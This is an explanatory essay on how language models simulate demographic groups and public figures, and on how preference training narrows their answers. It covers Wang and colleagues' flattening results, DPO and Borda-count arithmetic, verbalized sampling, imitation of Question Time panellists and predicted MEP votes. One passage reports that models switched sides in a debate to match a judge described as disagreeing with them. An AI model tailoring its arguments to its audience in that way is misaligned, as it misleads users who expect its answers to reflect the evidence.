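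The models also exaggerated the differences between groups, which supports the critics. When the prompt changed from one identity to another, their answers changed by more than people's did, and even by more than the outsiders' imitations, so the models were not simply copying a typical outsider.

Names helped with some of this. An author's name often appears next to her text, but her race usually does not, so Wang and colleagues replaced "a Black man" with "Darnell Pierre", and likewise used other names distinctive of Black or White men and women. Answers under the Black names were often closer to what Black participants had written, with exceptions such as Black men on Llama-2. White names helped less. A name also can't indicate that somebody has impaired vision, one of the identities where the problem was worst.

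### Less variety than people

The same study found flattening, the loss of variety within a group. All four models gave less varied answers than people on nearly every measure and for nearly every identity. In 100 answers, the GPT models typically used only three of the five points on the scale. Asked to speak as a non-binary person, the models often wrote about how hard it is to have their pronouns ignored. One real participant, who described himself as transmasculine, uses both "he" and "they", a complication the simulated answers missed.

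Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to the training loss, but the carbon tax arithmetic does not support this, so their claim needs separate evidence. Low temperature does not explain the flattening, because they sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A shortage of text from small groups cannot be the only cause either, since the models also flattened men and White people.

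Wang and colleagues' best evidence is Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. Its developer trained a pre-trained Llama model on instructions and answers, leaving out answers that refused or moralised. Its answers were still flatter than people's, so training a model to be cautious can't be the whole cause. But this training was also a form of post-training, and learning to answer like an assistant may be enough to narrow what a model writes. The two GPT models were the flattest of the four, which Wang and colleagues themselves attribute to the way OpenAI aligned them. A proper test would put the same questions to one model before and after post-training. Without that comparison, post-training explains the results at least as well as the loss does.

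Raising the temperature did not restore the missing variety. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 used as many unusual words and phrases as people did, but only because its answers had started to turn into nonsense. The answers still varied less than people's in meaning and on the five-point scale.

A user who only wants a wide range of ideas may not need demographic prompts. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues compared demographic prompts with astrological signs, personality types and short invented biographies, using questions such as what harm an app for renting personalities might do. On every model, at least one of these alternatives produced at least as wide a range of ideas as race, gender or age. The invented biographies produced the widest range on most models. Such prompts are therefore useful for brainstorming, but this gives no reason to think that any real group holds the resulting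 views.

### Newer models

The four models date from 2023, and assistants have changed a lot since. Wang and colleagues expected the problems to persist as long as developers train on web text in the same way. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) provide a partial check in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*. They asked five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families to describe themselves as members of 15 groups defined by race and gender. Descriptions of non-binary personas were the least varied and had the most words that set them apart from descriptions of men. Descriptions of Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were also more repetitive than those of other groups. Although every prompt was in English, the models sometimes switched out of English, in up to 10.5% of texts for Hispanic personas and no more than 0.8% for other groups.

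Names again reduced the stereotyping, and so did an interview format, in which the prompt gives the persona's identity as answers to an interviewer's questions. OLMo 2 did better overall than Llama 3.3, even though it has 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 has 70 billion. Lutz and colleagues found that newer models still produced flat and stereotyped portraits. But they compared the simulated self-descriptions with one another, not with what people in these groups write about themselves, so their study can't show whether the portraits resemble outsiders' descriptions.

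Two other studies had similar findings. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) examined personas defined by religion, gender and politics in Bangladesh. Human answers scored higher than the models' answers in every category on a scale for rating how people perceive a persona. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reports that when models generated whole populations, those populations leaned towards Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Some models also linked non-binary identities to a personality trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour, and the researchers knew of no literature supporting that link.

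Because stereotypes like these remain, misportrayal probably does too. However, a model can also repeat a stereotype that insiders share, or produce one that no outsider would think of. Testing whether today's assistants sound more like outsiders requires new answers from both groups, which are harder to collect now that more participants have an assistant to write their answers.

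## How training an assistant produces one default voice

A model pre-trained on text from both camps in the carbon tax debate produces arguments for a tax of 10 dollars on some runs and 50 on others. An assistant built from the same model tends to give a similar answer in a similar tone each time. Post-training accounts for much of this change, and its best-understood step is training on human comparisons of responses.

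*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure in three phases. Developers first fine-tune the pre-trained model on examples of good answers. The fine-tuned model then writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and human raters pick the better answer in each pair. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a single number, its reward. In the last phase, developers adjust the language model so that its answers receive higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model.

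The rewards have a definite meaning. In the Bradley-Terry model, which most of this work uses, the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

How often raters choose one answer over the other depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, raters choose each answer half the time. If the gap is 1, they choose the answer with the higher reward about 73% of the time.

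### From a reward to a probability

Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the probability of answer $y$ before the last phase and $\pi(y)$ for its probability afterwards. The last phase tries to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the model has moved, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain, which requires $r(y) - \beta \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ to be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the standard result:

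$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this training as preserving the original model "while exponentially tilting it by the reward", and gives the full derivation.

Suppose the fine-tuned model still argues for 10 dollars 60% of the time and for 50 dollars 40% of the time. Raters prefer the argument for 10 dollars in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward that is higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The weight of that answer is then multiplied by $e^{1/0.5} = e^2 \approx 7.39$, which gives $0.6 \times 7.39 = 4.43$ against 0.4 for the other answer. After rescaling, the model argues for 10 dollars about 92% of the time and for 50 dollars about 8% of the time, a more lopsided split than the raters' 73% to 27%.

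The reward can also overturn the original majority. With the same gap in favour of 50, the model would argue for 50 about 83% of the time. Even when raters mirror the two camps exactly, training still narrows the output somewhat. If 60% of raters always pick the argument for 10 and 40% always pick the argument for 50, the reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, and the model's split moves from 60/40 to 77/23. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it moves to 99/1.

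Researchers disagree about how to describe the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues say it maintains variety and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only opposes it. ("Mode collapse" is the usual name for a model's narrowing to a few answers.) The formula is consistent with both descriptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as $\beta$ approaches zero, only the answers with the highest reward remain. But if two answers have equal rewards, their ratio is unchanged at any $\beta$ above zero. The balance between the two camps' arguments after training therefore depends heavily on whether the reward model scores them differently, and by how much.

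The formula describes an optimum that real training only approximates. It also starts from the fine-tuned model, whose outputs may already differ in variety from those of the pre-trained model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples doesn't inherently narrow a model's outputs. Depending on the model and the data, the outputs can be too uniform or too varied.

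Some narrowing is deliberate, and Rafailov and colleagues give a good argument for it. A model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but it shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the subject. However, like lowering the temperature, the training procedure treats a minority view about taxes the same way as a mistake about physics, unless the raters' choices distinguish between them.

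### One score for raters who disagree

A reward model receives the prompt and the answer, but usually no information about the rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers prefer answers about topics other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from poor families. The reward model learns to score answers about the grant lower, so the assistant mentions it less. Most users benefit slightly from this change, but the students who needed the grant lose a great deal.

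Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in such cases, a single reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is how often it beats a randomly chosen alternative, averaged over the raters. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer.

The result can differ from majority rule. Suppose raters compare three answers, which argue for a carbon tax of 10 dollars (A), 50 dollars (B) and 80 dollars (C). A 51% majority wants a low tax and ranks the answers A, B, C. The other 49% rank them B, C, A.

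| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 dollars) | – | 51% | 51% | 0.51 |
| B (50 dollars) | 49% | – | 100% | 0.745 |
| C (80 dollars) | 49% | 0% | – | 0.245 |

A wins a majority against each rival, but B has by far the highest average because everybody prefers it to C. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count each answer's tie with itself, which changes the numbers but not the order.) Without C, A would have the higher average, so including an answer that no rater ranks first changes which of the other two gets the higher reward.

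Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these comparisons gives B a reward about 0.71 higher than A's. The fitted model therefore predicts that raters will choose B over A 67% of the time, but they actually choose A 51% of the time. A single reward per answer can't reproduce all three comparisons, so the fit is less accurate on the close one. If the language model initially gave each answer a third of the time and $\beta$ is again 0.5, it would end up arguing for 50 dollars about 78% of the time and for 10 dollars about 19%.

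It is debatable whether that outcome is bad. B is every rater's first or second choice, whereas A is the last choice of nearly half of them, so a committee might also settle on B. But the user can't see that the answer came from combining many raters' preferences. She gets a confident case for 50 dollars, which a narrow majority of the raters would have voted against.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their views, a weakness long known from elections. If the raters who favour a low tax pretend to prefer 80 dollars to 50 whenever they see those two answers, B's average falls to 0.49, C's rises to 0.50, and A wins with 0.51. Few raters are likely to attempt this for one tax question among thousands of prompts, but an organised group of volunteers could.

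According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if the disagreement among raters is the same kind of random noise for every answer. The rule goes wrong when a minority cares much more than the majority, as with the Pell Grant. Comparisons record which answer a rater preferred but not how strongly, and the paper proves that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the average benefit.

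Their partial remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores. They tried it on a public dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the model, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two. A developer could use such a drop as a warning that the raters are not all judging by the same standard, though someone would still have to decide what the assistant should say.

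Ordinary reward models also appear to handle disagreement badly in practice. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions, then compared the averages with scores from six highly ranked reward models. The scores followed human ratings less closely where raters disagreed, and also among answers that people rated about equally good. The second finding matters more for the formula, because if people on average like two answers equally but a reward model scores one of them higher by 1, training at $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies that answer's odds over the other by more than seven.

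### Where the Assistant sits among other characters

The default voice has a recognisable character as well as a set of probabilities over answers, which fits the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training refines one persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that character inside three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

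With help from Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers listed 275 roles, from editor and lawyer to ghost and pirate. For each role they wrote five prompts telling the model to play it, and they combined these with 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged how fully each answer was in character, and the researchers discarded those that weren't. They then averaged the model's internal activity over the words of the remaining answers. This produced one list of numbers per role, which can be treated as a direction inside the model. They recorded the default Assistant the same way, asking the same questions with no role or with an instruction such as "Respond as yourself".

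Just 4 to 19 dimensions, depending on the model, were enough to capture 70% of the variation among the roles. The most important dimension was nearly the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and hermits towards one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The default Assistant was almost at the extreme of this second end, but somewhere in the middle on the other leading dimensions.

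The role "generalist" was among the five closest to the Assistant in every model. "Interpreter" was also in the top five in Qwen and Llama, and "synthesizer" in Gemma and Llama. The furthest roles included the fool, the zealot and the narcissist in Gemma and Llama, and the poet, the leviathan and the pirate in Qwen.

These measurements compare patterns of internal activity, and the questions used brought out character rather than positions on policy. A generalist and a zealot can want the same carbon tax and differ only in how they argue for it. The Assistant's resemblance to the synthesizer role therefore doesn't show that it combines everyone's opinions into a moderate one, or that it gathers anybody's views before it answers. Finding out which opinions it gives requires asking it about them, and its answers will also depend on any rules its developer has written for contested topics.

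The study does help show how much of the Assistant remains when a user asks for a different character. Lu and colleagues picked 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as researcher and lawyer. They had noticed that models typically accepted such roles while still identifying as an AI, for example by introducing themselves as a language model that could offer legal advice. The researchers then shifted the models' internal activity away from the Assistant's end. A slight shift made the models more willing to take on the character fully, and a stronger one made them sound mystical or theatrical. A simulated lawyer may therefore start out as the Assistant with legal knowledge, though a pirate or a poet may keep less of the Assistant because those roles are further from it.

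The dimension seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues fed the same answers to the pre-trained version of Gemma, they found nearly identical main directions. In pre-trained models, moving towards the Assistant's end mostly brings out helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. This suggests that the default voice comes from characters already in the training text, and that post-training makes one group of similar characters the starting point.

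### How narrow the answers are

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence on opinions. It gave language models multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared the probabilities they assigned to each option with the American public's answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had been trained on human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, even on questions that divide the public. That model is long obsolete, but the study's design has an advantage over some later work because the polls already show how people's answers divide, which provides a baseline for judging the model's answers.

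The large recent studies measure wording and ideas. Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each from every model, at a temperature of 1. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were, on a scale where 1 means identical. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity exceeded 0.8.

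Different models' responses also resembled each other, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used phrases such as "sleek, without compromising" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. Two models gave the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, though this is less surprising because both belong to the Qwen family. If these results carry over to opinions, a user who consults three assistants may get less independent advice than she thinks.

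In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted 1,250 answers and saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They also obtained answers from 43 of the models in the original project, and used another language model to label what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the older ones, but weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the older ones. So the answers had one dominant idea and many rare ones. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried.

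Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is that 0.8 looks extreme only beside the figure Jiang and colleagues gave for reference, a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a length and much of their vocabulary, even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. The typical similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them passed 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' own tests, which used a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of all pairs passed 0.8. The repetition is real, but that share is about two to three times the share for pairs with different ideas, a smaller excess than the comparison with unrelated requests implies.

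Neither study shows how varied people's answers would be. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, so people might often choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use the results. The studies also don't isolate the cause of the repetition. Jiang and colleagues say it might come from pre-training data, post-training, or models learning from each other's output.

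### The pull of familiar wording

Resolving the previous section's puzzle about flattened answers requires comparing models before and after post-training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this for creative writing in *Verbalized Sampling* and found that post-training reduces variety. They also proposed a cause, typicality bias, that would reduce variety even if the reward model learned the raters' preferences perfectly. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour the more typical of two equally good answers.

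To test for it, they took 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers from a public dataset in which raters had scored correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, meaning the one whose wording a pre-trained model gave a higher probability. The effect's weight, $\alpha$, was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5.

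Adding this preference to the reward changes the formula. If $r_{\text{true}}$ is the part of the reward that reflects real usefulness, then

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

When two answers are equally useful, the last factor cancels and only the exponent matters. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the carbon tax split of 60/40 becomes about 69/31, just as it does at a temperature of 0.5. This can happen even if no rater has a view about the tax. Raters only need to slightly prefer the more familiar argument, which comes from whichever camp has written more.

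Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average probability per piece of text, but the formula uses the probability of a whole answer, so their estimates can't be used in it directly. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A more typical answer may be clearer or better organised, and a rater who prefers it for that reason isn't showing a bias. The study provides good evidence that raters tend to prefer typical text, but weaker evidence that this tendency explains most of the narrowing.

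### Asking for several answers at once

If training has narrowed the single answer, the user can ask for several answers at once. Verbalized Sampling, the technique that gives the paper its title, does this with a prompt such as "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The reasoning is that the most likely reply depends on the kind of request. A model asked for one joke will most likely give the stock joke, but a model asked for five jokes with probabilities will most likely give a varied list.

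The researchers tried this on models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Their diversity score runs from 0 to 100, and higher means that the answers differ more in meaning:

| | One answer at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Larger models gained more than smaller ones. The method recovers about two-thirds of the pre-trained model's variety, by the paper's estimate, so at least some of the missing variety was still in the model but ordinary prompts didn't bring it out. Most of the gain in the table, though, comes from asking for a list, even without probabilities. Human judges saw the same pattern with jokes. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the variety at 1.83 for single answers, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities.

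*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from asking for probabilities. Verbalized Sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. On a set of simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o, allowed up to 100 answers, covered 93% with the plain request and 87% with the probabilities added. A small Llama model did slightly better with the probabilities.

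Other prompts can also help, within limits. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would produce. Among the answers whose main idea could be identified, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Developers can also intervene during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes several that reward unusual answers or keep good but rare ones in the training data. Jiang and colleagues favour adding such methods because users would not have to choose the right prompt.

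Some evidence suggests that Verbalized Sampling also makes simulated people more realistic. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had models play participants in an earlier experiment in which one person tried to persuade another to give part of a small payment to charity. The simulated donations matched the real ones more closely with Verbalized Sampling than with direct prompting. GPT-4.1 with Verbalized Sampling did about as well as a smaller model that the researchers had trained on the real conversations, though the simulated participants still wrote in a more complicated style than the real ones.

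For the carbon tax, a user could ask for five positions and the share of people who hold each. She would probably see the case for 50 dollars even if the assistant normally argues for 10, which alone may justify the longer prompt. The percentages are less dependable because the model generates them like any other text. Even if they matched its pre-training data perfectly, they would measure how common each position is in that text rather than how many people hold it.

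## Asking what a public figure would say in a debate

Unlike Ann, the Toronto nurse, who has published nothing, a politician leaves a long record of speeches, interviews and votes. Suppose the user from the wage example has agreed to debate her local MP on the minimum wage and wants to know what he will say. She can ask a model in several ways, each of which gives it different information to work from.

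If she asks the model to answer as the MP and supplies only his name, it has to rely on what it learned about him in training, which is a great deal for a prime minister but may be very little for most politicians. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, gave a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, only the names of members of the European Parliament and had it reason about how each would vote. It mentioned the correct political group at least once for only 150 of 653 members, though it may have learned other members' groups without mentioning them.

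She could instead ask the model to predict what the MP would say. The model would have the same knowledge, but writing as an observer, it could say that the MP will probably oppose the rise, or that he has always dodged the subject. A character speaking in the first person rarely admits that kind of doubt about his own opinions.

Pasting in a biography helps with an obscure politician because it supplies at least his party and career. The model has to fill in the rest from text about similar people, as it does with Ann.

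The model can also write both sides of a debate between the MP and the user. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for the side that matches what the paper calls their prior beliefs, so the MP's case may be weak if those beliefs favor the user's side. When models in the same experiments could choose which side to defend, they often switched if the prompt described a judge who disagreed with them, so telling a model who will be listening can change which side it argues.

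### The ideological Turing test

A user may care less about this MP than about a fair version of his case. In a 2011 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a standard for that, the ideological Turing test. A person passes by stating an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold it. Paul Krugman had claimed that liberals can do this for conservatives but not vice versa, and Caplan wanted to test that claim. He offered to join five liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would take the same test among libertarians.

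The judges have to hold the view being imitated. One commenter under the post suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would find it much easier to fool other liberals than to fool conservatives. The judges also shouldn't know who the impostor is. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), a libertarian who had tried to argue like a liberal reported that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. But the readers already knew he was a libertarian, which made them more suspicious.

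A language model has learned from a lot of text by people on each side, which should help it pass the test. Caplan regarded passing as a sign of objectivity and wisdom, since a person can't do it without having listened to opponents. The same inference doesn't hold for a model, which might pass by repeating the most common arguments in their usual wording. The test is still useful to someone preparing for a debate. If the MP's supporters can't tell the model's case from their own, she is practising against the arguments they use. She still won't know which arguments the MP will choose, or whether he disagrees with his party.

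### Imitating *Question Time* panellists

In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) studied imitations of named people on a large scale. They took questions and answers from 30 episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which a panel answers audience questions. Half the speakers were politicians, and the rest included business people, journalists and medical experts. The researchers dropped the few speakers without a Wikipedia page, which left 520 real answers from 112 people.

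GPT-4 Turbo then wrote an imitation of each answer. Its prompt contained the question and the first paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article, which typically gives origin, party and offices held. It had to write about 200 words in a conversational tone, without naming the speaker. The model could also draw on what it had learned in training, which may have included reports of the programmes because they had aired well before its release.

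The 948 raters were a representative sample of British adults, and they didn't know that a machine had written any of the answers. One group saw single answers with the speaker's name. They rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers, meaning more likely to be something the speaker had said in a debate. The gap between the average ratings was 0.66 standard deviations (an effect size of $d = 0.66$). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen imitation would score higher than a randomly chosen real answer about 68% of the time. The gaps in coherence and relevance were larger, at 1.25 and 1.23.

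A second group saw the real answer and the imitation side by side and said which was more authentic. They still favoured the imitation, but only slightly ($d$ = 0.22). Here $d$ measures how far the average preference was from neutral, so it isn't on quite the same scale as the earlier figure. A third group rated single answers shown with the biography given to the model, and the gap was 0.28. The safer conclusion is that the imitations were at least as believable as the real answers, rather than much more believable.

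To check whether raters would believe anything that looked like a debate transcript, Herbold and colleagues showed some members of the third group a real answer under the name and biography of a randomly chosen other speaker. Raters found these answers less authentic than real answers with the right name ($d$ = 0.46) and less authentic than the imitations ($d$ = 0.71), so they did pay attention to whether the words suited the speaker. But a randomly chosen speaker often has a different party or profession, and a rater can notice that a Conservative minister is talking like a trade unionist without knowing anything else about either. The control doesn't show that raters could spot an answer that was wrong for the speaker but typical of someone with the same party and profession.

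Raters judged that about half of the imitations differed in content from the real answers and about a third were similar. Imitations that made different points from the speaker were about as believable as those that made the same points. The correlation between similarity and perceived authenticity was −0.16, which Herbold and colleagues do not regard as a notable pattern.

This doesn't mean that half of the imitations were wrong, because a politician who answered the same question on two nights might well make different points each time. The study didn't measure that variation, or record whether each imitation took the same side as the politician. "Different content" could therefore include both a small error, such as a different argument for the same policy, and a serious one, such as an argument against it.

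Real panellists also used phrases such as "I think" far more often than the imitations, which had a more varied vocabulary and repeated more words from the question. These differences in style did not lower the imitations' ratings for authenticity, although in preliminary work a detection program told imitations from real answers with 89% accuracy. The raters seem to have been comparing tidy prose with the transcribed speech of people under pressure on television. Some may also have expected a well-known person to speak well.

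### Predicting votes

Votes are a better test of accuracy than speeches because a predicted vote can be checked against the real one. Kreutner and colleagues collected 27,770 votes that 710 members of the European Parliament cast on 47 important proposals in 2024. They chose Llama 3.1 because its stated training cut-off came before these votes, though they could not verify the date. They also tested Qwen2.5, whose developer hasn't published a cut-off date.

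For each vote, they told the model to take on the identity of a member, who could vote for or against, or abstain. The fullest description gave the member's name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European group. To explain the proposal, the prompt included each group representative's speech about it, with the names of people and parties removed. This gave the model quite a lot of help, since it could look for the speech that best suited the member's party.

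About 77% of the real votes were in favour, so a program that always predicts "for" is right 77% of the time without using any information about who is voting. The researchers therefore used a stricter score, weighted F1. For each of the three options, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that option that were right with the share of real votes for that option that it predicted correctly. The always-"for" program gets $2 \times 0.77 \times 1 / (0.77 + 1) = 0.87$ on that option and zero on the other two. Weighting each option by how common it was gives an overall score of $0.77 \times 0.87 \approx 0.67$. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.793 when it wrote out its reasoning before voting.

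The smaller Llama model showed which parts of the description helped:

| What the prompt said about the member | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always predict "for") | 0.666 |
| Name only | 0.681 |
| Name and European group | 0.718 |
| Name and national party | 0.722 |
| All attributes | 0.728 |

The name added little by itself. Adding the national party brought the score almost to its highest level, so the model was mostly predicting how a party's members vote. That often works, because most members follow their party. The best model got a group's majority position right in 86% of cases. In the centre-left and centrist groups, most of its mistakes were about members who broke with their group. Members of the same simulated party disagreed with each other almost as much as real ones did but, as with Ann and Beth, the model may have picked the wrong dissenters.

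The best model also almost never predicted an abstention, and its predictions were least accurate for the groups at the far left and right of the chamber. Without a persona, it voted for 43 of the 47 proposals. Kreutner and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't capture the strategy behind real votes. A member whose national party and European group disagree may abstain to avoid offending either and hurting their career, but a simulated member has no such incentive.

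Writing out reasons before predicting a vote raised the larger Llama model's score from 0.772 to 0.793. But some of the reasons used details of the politician's life to argue plausibly for a vote the politician hadn't cast. A reader who saw only the explanation couldn't tell whether the prediction was correct.

### A model trained on one philosopher

Both studies relied on short descriptions. A developer can instead train a model further on the person's own writing, which gives it far more of that person's vocabulary and arguments. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, further trained GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, who wrote about consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without choosing the best ones. Their 425 participants, who included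 25 experts on his work, tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

The experts were right 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. On two questions, one about whether a robot could have beliefs and one about free will, the experts picked one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own.

The experts had to tell Dennett's answer from four imitations on each question, so 51% is a better result than it sounds. If we extend the Bradley-Terry rule to five answers and treat the four imitations as equally convincing, experts would choose Dennett's answer over any single imitation about 81% of the time. They also had an advantage over the *Question Time* raters, since they knew his work well and knew that most of the answers were fake.

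None of this tested whether the model's answers matched Dennett's views, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues warned that its output was not a reliable guide to them. A model trained on a philosopher's books learns how he argues, and can produce similar arguments for positions he would reject. GPT-3 is now very old, and a current model trained the same way would presumably fool more experts, but we would still have to compare its answers with his to know whether it was more accurate.

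### Debaters who drift

An imitation that starts out accurate may not stay that way over a long debate. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had a model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, including their positions on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. In each debate, a Republican and a Democrat argued with a third character, described only as "You are an American", who represented the model's own leaning. Before the debate and after each round, every character rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. The researchers kept these ratings out of the conversation so they couldn't influence later speeches.

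The third character's rating barely moved, and the partisans drifted towards it. On every topic except immigration, it began close to the Democrat's, so the Republican moved more. The partisans drifted in the same way when the researchers removed the third character, so it can't have been persuading them. Two Republicans debating each other also became more moderate. Real people tend to become more polarised when they talk with like-minded people, as in a study the researchers cite of Labour and Conservative supporters in England.

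The best evidence on the cause of the drift comes from changing the model. The researchers had a Republican character answer 100 political questions 20 times each, then trained Mistral 7B on the answers. When they reran the debates with the same life stories, all three characters shifted in the Republican direction. The drift therefore depends at least partly on the model's own leaning, and simulating the same debate with two different models could produce different results.

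Taubenfeld and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and two small open models, all now obsolete. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) followed their procedure with six newer models, including GPT-6-sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1. The characters were ordinary Koreans discussing policy questions, such as whether to protect the environment through penalties or voluntary effort. Six characters debated for three rounds, usually three on each side.

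Between 35% and 50% of the characters changed sides. On six of seven questions, debates ended with similar splits whether they began with everyone in favour, everyone against or an even split. The pattern was much the same in 2024, but a further control changes how to interpret it. In the control, each character spoke for three rounds without seeing what anyone else had said. In five of the six models, these groups ended with almost the same split as the groups that had debated, so most of the changes of mind did not require an opponent's argument.

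The result also suggests that characters don't always return to the model's own opinion. The debates ended on the side most characters had chosen in a survey beforehand. On a question about climate strategy, 97% of GPT-6-sol's characters chose one position, but only 1% of its answers without a persona did. On climate technology, the figures were 12% and 100%. On those questions, the characters apparently moved towards the positions the model predicts for such people, which were nearly the opposite of its default answers.

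In all six models, far fewer characters changed sides when each began by restating its starting position in one line. This worked as well as a full opening speech. If the user already knows the MP's position, she should therefore put it in the prompt and have him state it early, but she may then get an MP who can't change his mind. Debates in which nobody changed position scored at least as well on most measures of discussion quality, so a reader couldn't have identified them by their quality.

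Other recent work suggests drift varies a good deal between models and methods. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Republican characters again moved towards the centre while Democrats stayed fairly steady. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared how simulated and real people revised their opinions after reading messages from others, and found significant differences for some models but not all. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated civic meetings and found that training models on earlier dialogue reduced their average drift on one measure from 0.128 to 0.080, with improvements in 12 of 18 comparisons.

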